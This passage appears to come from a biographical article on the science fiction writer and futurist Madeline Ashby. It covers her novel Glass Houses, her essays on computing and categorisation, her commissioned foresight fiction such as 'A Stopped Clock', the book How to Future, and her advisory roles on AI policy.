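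*Glass Houses* may originally have been called *Upstart*. In 2016 Ashby told Postscripts to Darkness that Tor would publish a novel "tentatively titled *Upstart*" the following year, but no novel of that name appeared. In *Use the Corkscrew*, an essay from August 2024, she wrote that she had been "on the hook" for *Glass Houses* since 2016 and had wrestled with it for seven years. The publisher and the dates fit, and *Upstart* would be a good title for a novel about a start-up. But the essay doesn't mention *Upstart*, which may have been a different book.

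Ashby explains the delay by saying that her editor at Tor, Miriam Weinberg, told her every draft belonged to a different genre. At various times the novel was near-future science fiction, a locked-room mystery and a spy novel. She and Weinberg eventually needed a flow chart to keep track of the murders.

Most reviewers liked the book. Reactor's reviewer praised Ashby's depiction of Kristen's physical experience of working with men, including unwanted touching and their reactions to her scars. Library Journal's reviewer called the future "eerily familiar" and recommended the book to readers of Patricia Highsmith. Doctorow considered it a major advance in Ashby's career, but he was not a detached critic because he was about to appear with her on the book tour.

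Kara was less impressed. She found the flashbacks richer than the island chapters, where something bad happens and everyone becomes slightly more frightened, but little else can change before the climax. She admired the novel's treatment of misogyny but thought its criticism of big technology companies was mostly quips. The two subjects are harder to separate than she allows, because much of the book's case against Wuv lies in Kristen's job, where sexism determines who does the emotional work and who gets the credit for inventing a machine to do it. Still, readers who want to know how a company could put a price on a feeling, or how the trade would affect its customers, will probably learn less than the premise leads them to expect.

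### Journalism and the argument against sorting people

By 2016, Ashby was living in Toronto and writing a column for the *Ottawa Citizen*. Some profiles still present the column as current, but the biography printed with *Use the Corkscrew* in 2024 doesn't mention it. That biography lists BoingBoing, *Slate*, *MIT Technology Review*, *WIRED* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that have published her. An undated York University biography adds essays and criticism for io9 and Tor.com.

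In a 2016 interview with Postscripts to Darkness, Ashby gave an early version of an argument that she later made at length. She said that shops and streaming services offer so much that they have to label and filter it, but the filters push each customer into "a very narrow place". In her view, the easiest way to keep people buying is to sell them another version of what they bought before, and nobody in that business cares whether the customer's mind expands.

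In *Use the Corkscrew*, a guest essay for the site Stone Soup, she applied this to people. Commentators often complain that public debate no longer has room for ambiguity, and Ashby blamed computing. She argued that the way we compute influences how we categorise, and that our categories influence what we value. In her account, people had always had to interpret statistics and could use them to mislead, but computation gives meaning to the numbers themselves. Early computers worked from punch cards, which could hold very little information about a person.

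Ashby's main example was Dehomag, IBM's German subsidiary, which supplied punch-card technology for Nazi censuses from 1933. American officials used the same technology to intern Japanese Americans. She wrote that in both countries a single number stood in for a person's beliefs, habits and family history. She had written her undergraduate history thesis on part of this process, and by the end of the year she and her classmates were all having the same nightmares.

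She then turned to the novelist Umberto Eco, who wrote that fascism treats disagreement as treason. She argued that fascism, like early computing, "prefers for things to be one thing". Under fascism, she suggested, a woman must be either Black or Indian, and either a mother or childless, with no allowance for stepmothers. She presumably meant Kamala Harris, who was then running for president.

The history supports a more limited claim than Ashby's, which is that computing is the reason people dislike ambiguity. Governments sorted people by race and religion long before they had machines to help, and the Nazis chose their categories for reasons unrelated to the size of a punch card. Punch cards did harm by making it much faster to count and find the people in a category.

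The argument works better for Wuv. Ashby points out that "ambiguity" comes from a Latin verb meaning to dispute or be in doubt. Feelings are often ambiguous in this sense. People can be angry and relieved at once, not know what they feel, or disagree with a friend who thinks they look upset. A machine that is supposed to detect what someone *really* feels leaves them no way to dispute its reading. If Kristen said she wasn't angry, Wuv's software could treat her tone of voice as further evidence that she was.

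## Foresight consulting and her present role, 2011 to 2026

Ashby began consulting in 2011, the year she finished her foresight degree and sold *vN*. She seems to have found the work through Cory Doctorow, who had bought her first story. He had just written a novella for the Tomorrow Project, in which the chipmaker Intel commissioned stories from science fiction writers. Brian David Johnson, Intel's chief futurist, ran the project, and Ashby was also under contract to him by the time she handed in her research paper.

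Johnson paid novelists because Intel had to design chips five or ten years before anyone would use them. The company therefore needed some idea of what people would want to do with their devices by then, he told the BBC in an interview quoted by Boing Boing (2011). He called the stories science fiction prototypes. A science fiction prototype is a short story commissioned to explore how a technology, service or trend might affect people's lives. Intel's engineers and product teams discussed the stories, and the company published them for anyone to read and use.

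Fiction was one of several ways Intel studied its future customers. Johnson wrote in Intel's *The Tomorrow Project Anthology* that the company's labs also spent a lot of time listening to people and studying how technology affected their lives. In a section of Intel's *Imagining The Future and Building It Anthology* on how science fiction can change the future, he credited his colleague Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, with some of the most interesting thinking he had heard that year.

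Ashby said in *Sci-Fi Authors Charlie Jane Anders and Madeline Ashby on Imagining the Future* that by 2019 she was producing more prototypes and scenarios for clients than short stories of her own, and that her agent probably wished she did less client work.

### How a commissioned story is made

A job starts with the client's question, which may be narrow or very broad. Some clients send Ashby a huge document about a product already in development. Others want a story about a world without antibiotics. She gave more examples in *A futurist-novelist explains how strategic forecasting helps build better tomorrows*, an essay she wrote for Britain's Royal Society of Arts some time after December 2022. One client needed "a near-term nuclear exchange future for the Eastern seaboard", and another wanted a scenario about an attack on a smart city's infrastructure.

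She compares the next stage to bespoke tailoring. She asks what form the story should take, what it is for and where people will encounter it. It may become a comic, a film, a museum exhibit or a physical object from the imagined future. Then she does the research. Depending on the job, she reads the client's internal data, interviews the people with most at stake or, as Ashby puts it on her website, does her own homework and brings a fresh perspective. She uses this material to draft a rough version of the future, then writes a story around it and cuts repeatedly until it fits.

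When she writes, she asks how people will really behave around the thing she is describing and what else they might use it for. Clients have told her they value the uses their designers ignored. She most likes being asked for a story about the worst that can happen. She said in 2019 that few clients ask for one, but those who do get the best results.

The client then uses the finished story to start a discussion. Ashby sees an advantage in using a story to raise a problem without declaring any person or policy right or wrong. A manager who would resent a memo about a project's flaws may be willing to talk about why a fictional customer couldn't get out of the house. The client makes any decisions later.

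People sometimes ask Ashby if she is like Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who calculates the future of a galactic empire. She answers that Seldon does quantitative work and she does qualitative work, which is about how people behave and why. A forecaster might estimate the chance and cost of a citywide power cut next winter, while Ashby would write about somebody trying to get to work during one. Her story could show that the city's emergency plan relies on phones that would be dead, but the city couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on generators, because that depends on how likely the power cut is.

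### "A Stopped Clock"

Ashby wrote "A Stopped Clock" for *War Stories from the Future*, edited by Cole (2015), the first fiction collection from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs. The collection was meant to help people in defence think about armed and social conflict. General Martin Dempsey, who wrote the introduction, expected little from the stories as predictions and said that a writer who got the future right had probably been too cautious or merely lucky. He wanted readers to use the stories as a mental laboratory and to refute the authors' conclusions if they could.

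The story is about a cyberattack on a Korean city, as seen by two ageing street vendors. Ha-eun sells kimchi fried rice and Jun-seo sells spicy rice cakes at the next stall. Business is poor because people rarely go outside any more. One winter night, the sixty-storey tower across the street goes dark and then lights up again. Jun-seo notices that even the emergency lights in the stairwells went out. Ha-eun checks her watch, which normally warns her of brownouts and bad weather, and finds no alert.

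The next night the traffic lights start flickering between red and green. Ha-eun thinks they should tell someone, but each city department has its own online terminal and there is no single place to report the problem. She assumes the authorities already know. While Jun-seo is checking the next intersection, both sets of lights turn green and four self-driving cars crash. One of the cars announces that help is on the way, but nobody comes until Jun-seo phones the police.

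On the third day, Ha-eun reaches the station where she changes trains and finds the platform packed. Announcements keep saying a train is coming while more passengers arrive by escalator. A fight breaks out. The station is supposed to track everyone's location and pulse through their watches and send attendants when something goes wrong, but Ha-eun realises that it can no longer track them. She hadn't noticed because her watch still told the time and received email. An old man falls onto the tracks, two schoolboys jump down to help him, and the train arrives.

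She walks across the city to find Jun-seo, who has sold all his food to people stranded by the blackout and is waiting for her in the snow. Four days later, the army is running warming stations where the very young and the very old may stay for ninety minutes. Shops take cash or barter, but hardly anyone can add up a bill. The two vendors have plenty of rice but have run out of propane to cook it. Jun-seo proposes marriage, partly because hospitals and the licensing office treat families better, and they plan to leave for the country.

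A planner could look for several of this city's weaknesses in a real one. The vendors see two warning signs before the disaster at the station, but have nowhere to report them. Everyone treats the absence of an alert as evidence of safety. The watches fail only in part, which is worse than failing completely, because people would have noticed a dead watch. The station apparently cannot close its escalators or stop a train without data from the passengers' devices. During the recovery, the army requisitions the food from Ha-eun's stall and has slow trainees hand out meals, although the city is full of people who cook for crowds every day.

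An ordinary risk assessment could easily miss some of these points because it might assess the failure of power, traffic and rail separately. Ashby follows one woman, Ha-eun, through all three. Ha-eun also has resources that a planner could mistake for backwardness, such as the cash she keeps in a station locker and her memory of an earlier currency crisis.

Ashby's readers at the Atlantic Council would learn much more from the story about looking after civilians than about stopping an enemy. She never says who is responsible for the attack or how one intruder could reach building controls, traffic lights, trains and watches. Real operators may keep some of those systems separate, and a security engineer could reasonably object that she leaves out their defences.

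### Clients on the record

Ashby has published work for a few clients. "Permacultures" appeared in the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Cautions Dreams and Curiosities Anthology* (2013), which has a foreword by Johnson. The center, at Arizona State University, brings writers together with scientists and engineers. It was also a partner in the series that included "Domestic Violence", and Ashby wrote "Death on Mars" for another of its projects. Through that job, she consulted people at NASA, one of whom later spoke by video to the science fiction film class she taught at OCAD University.

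In 2013, the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, commissioned stories from Ashby and five other writers, including Doctorow, Warren Ellis and Bruce Sterling. *An Aura of Familiarity* explains that the institute wanted stories connected to its research on "networked matter", a future in which ordinary objects are part of computer networks. Ashby contributed "Social Services", a smart home story.

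On her website, Ashby also names the World Health Organization, the World Bank, the Smithsonian Institution, the innovation agency Nesta and the consultancy SciFutures. Her biography in the *Imaginary College*, the Center for Science and the Imagination's list of fellows, adds the research institute Data & Society. These biographies give no titles, dates or subjects for the work, so any of these names could represent a year of collaboration or a single afternoon's workshop. The omissions aren't suspicious, since clients in this business often pay for stories about unreleased products.

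### *How to Future*

*How to Future: Leading and Sense-making in an Age of Hyperchange* (2020) is a practical guide to foresight that Ashby worked on with Scott Smith of the consultancy Changeist, another of her clients. According to Locus, she co-wrote it, but on her website she calls herself a contributor. In her essay for the RSA, she calls it "our book" but says Smith lays out the process in it, so the method is probably mainly his.

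In the essay, Ashby lists the six stages of the process. To avoid the disaster in "A Stopped Clock", a transit agency might use them as follows.

1. **Scoping.** The agency decides what it is asking and how far ahead to look, for example how passengers will move through its stations in 2040.
2. **Sensing and scanning.** Staff collect signs of change, such as new ticketing devices, an ageing population and attacks on other railways.
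3. **Sense-making and mapping.** They sort this material and work out how the pieces affect each other. More automation may mean fewer attendants on the platforms.
4. **Scenario development.** They describe several possible futures, including some in which the devices work and some in which they don't.
5. **Storytelling and prototyping.** Somebody like Ashby puts a passenger into one of those futures, in a story or an object that the board can discuss.
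6. **Ongoing assessment.** The agency keeps checking which changes are really happening and revises the earlier stages.

Fiction is the fifth stage, and its quality depends on the stages before it. If nobody at the agency had noticed that the number of attendants was falling, the writer would have had no reason to leave them out of the story. Ashby thinks problems often start even earlier, because people who disagree about the past can't agree on a preferred future.

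She says she and Smith designed the book for use anywhere from a community centre basement to an executive's corner office. This responds to a limitation of the field. The Atlantic's *The Library of Possible Futures* points out that paying clients often set the agenda for professional futurists, who can therefore imagine interstellar colonies more easily than the abolition of prisons. The article praises *How to Future* for trying to open the methods to people with other goals. A community group that learns the six stages from the book will still have to find its own time and money to carry them out.

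### Do the stories change decisions?

Johnson wrote that Intel used stories like these to inform its technological development. But he ran the programme, and "inform" could mean anything from redesigning a chip to prompting a discussion. Ashby made a more modest claim in 2019, when she said that organisations use fiction to enhance a conversation about a particular thing. She also said that one of her stories had only ever had six readers. Her fellow panellist Charlie Jane Anders, also a novelist, saw plenty of lip service to *Star Trek* and *Black Mirror* in public policy but little deep consideration of science fiction.

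Six readers may be enough if they run the company, but outsiders can't find out whether those six cancelled a dangerous product or enjoyed the story and changed nothing. None of Ashby's published commissions comes with a record of anyone making a different decision because of it.

The best-known success Ashby cites for her profession is Pierre Wack's work at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, which she says helped the company avoid the worst of the oil shock. Wack used scenarios, so his example supports foresight in general, but it doesn't show that turning a scenario into a short story makes it more effective.

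In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Center for Science and the Imagination founder Ed Finn argues that people are bad at statistics and complex risks but generally good at stories, which can hold ambiguity and contradiction. Ashby makes a similar argument, starting with ignored warnings. Southwest Airlines cancelled almost 17,000 flights during a storm in December 2022, mainly because of outdated scheduling software that union leaders had complained about for years. She argues that people in power dismiss such warnings because they don't want to hear how they might lose that power. A story can make the danger feel immediate. She says the danger should become as real to the amygdala, a part of the brain that reacts to threats, as a jump scare in a horror film.

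But in the same essay, Ashby also explains the problem with relying on that reaction. A mugging feels more real than wage theft, she writes, so police budgets prioritise muggings even though wage theft is far more common. A frightening story about a cyberattack could distort a city's budget in the same way. The client still needs someone to estimate how likely the attack is and what else the money could buy, so a prototype is probably more useful for finding risks that nobody has listed than for ranking the ones already on the list.

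### Work on AI policy

In November 2018 Ashby joined the advisory board of AI Policy Futures, a project of the Center for Science and the Imagination and the Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America. Doctorow was also on the board. According to New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), the organisers thought public discussion of AI kept repeating the hopes and fears of *I, Robot* and *The Terminator*. They planned to spend a year classifying the AI in existing science fiction, holding a workshop for writers and experts, and commissioning new stories and essays. The Hewlett Foundation paid for the launch.

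Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) appear to report the results in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*. They analysed almost 100 recent works about AI and interviewed technologists, writers and other experts. They then commissioned six stories on the themes of intelligence and justice, each with a nonfiction response, which *Slate* published in 2019 and 2020. They concluded that people struggle to say where a machine intelligence begins and ends, or how far it acts for itself, and so find it hard to govern. Ashby had already written about this problem in "The Chair".

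It is unclear how much Ashby contributed as an adviser. "Domestic Violence" appeared in 2018, too early to be one of the six stories. She still lists herself as a member of the AI Policy Futures Group, but the organisers planned a one-year project, so her appointment may have ended.

Her other advisory post is at XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions for new technology. XPRIZE's *Sci-Fi Advisory* page lists her among dozens of writers, including Karl Schroeder, who had suggested that she study foresight, and Margaret Atwood. When the advisory council began in 2017, GeekWire reported that its first project would be a set of stories about airline passengers who leave Tokyo for San Francisco and arrive twenty years in the future. Ashby finished *reV* in Geneva in 2019, while she was there for AI for Good, a United Nations conference. Her role at the conference is unclear.

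Ashby has said little in public about the generative AI systems that have spread since 2022. In the RSA essay she complained about visions of the future with delivery drones and smart mirrors but no dirt, illness, poverty or protest. She compared them to what an AI image generator produces when asked to draw the future, "a slurry of genuine human creativity machined into a fine paste". She was criticizing bland futurism more than the software. She doesn't appear to have made any prominent statement on AI regulation or catastrophic AI risk between 2023 and 2026.

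### Her position in 2026

In August 2026, Ashby's website still described her as a freelance consulting futurist and science fiction writer in Toronto. Its biography omits *Glass Houses*, her 2024 novel and apparently her latest book, so parts of it may be several years old. The Center for Science and the Imagination also still listed her as a fellow in 2026. She doesn't seem to have taken a newer post.

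Ashby offers five services:

- **Workshop facilitation:** structured discussions of possible futures, led by "a facilitator who writes about killer robots".
- **Foresight consulting:** research into which trends matter to a client, which are hype and which of the client's assumptions need updating.
- **Keynote speaking:** talks and panels, for audiences from Comic-Con to a community meeting.
- **Story consulting and narrative design:** help for writers' rooms whose imagined futures need research, and for companies that need a metaphor to explain a technology.
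- **Scenario development and design fiction:** stories and invented objects that test a strategy, look for points of failure or show what a report's numbers mean in everyday life.

Through the fourth service, Ashby sells her foresight training to other storytellers, though for most of her career she has sold her skills as a novelist to planners. A television writer who hires her to make an imagined city believable may ask her much the same questions as an official worried about a real one.
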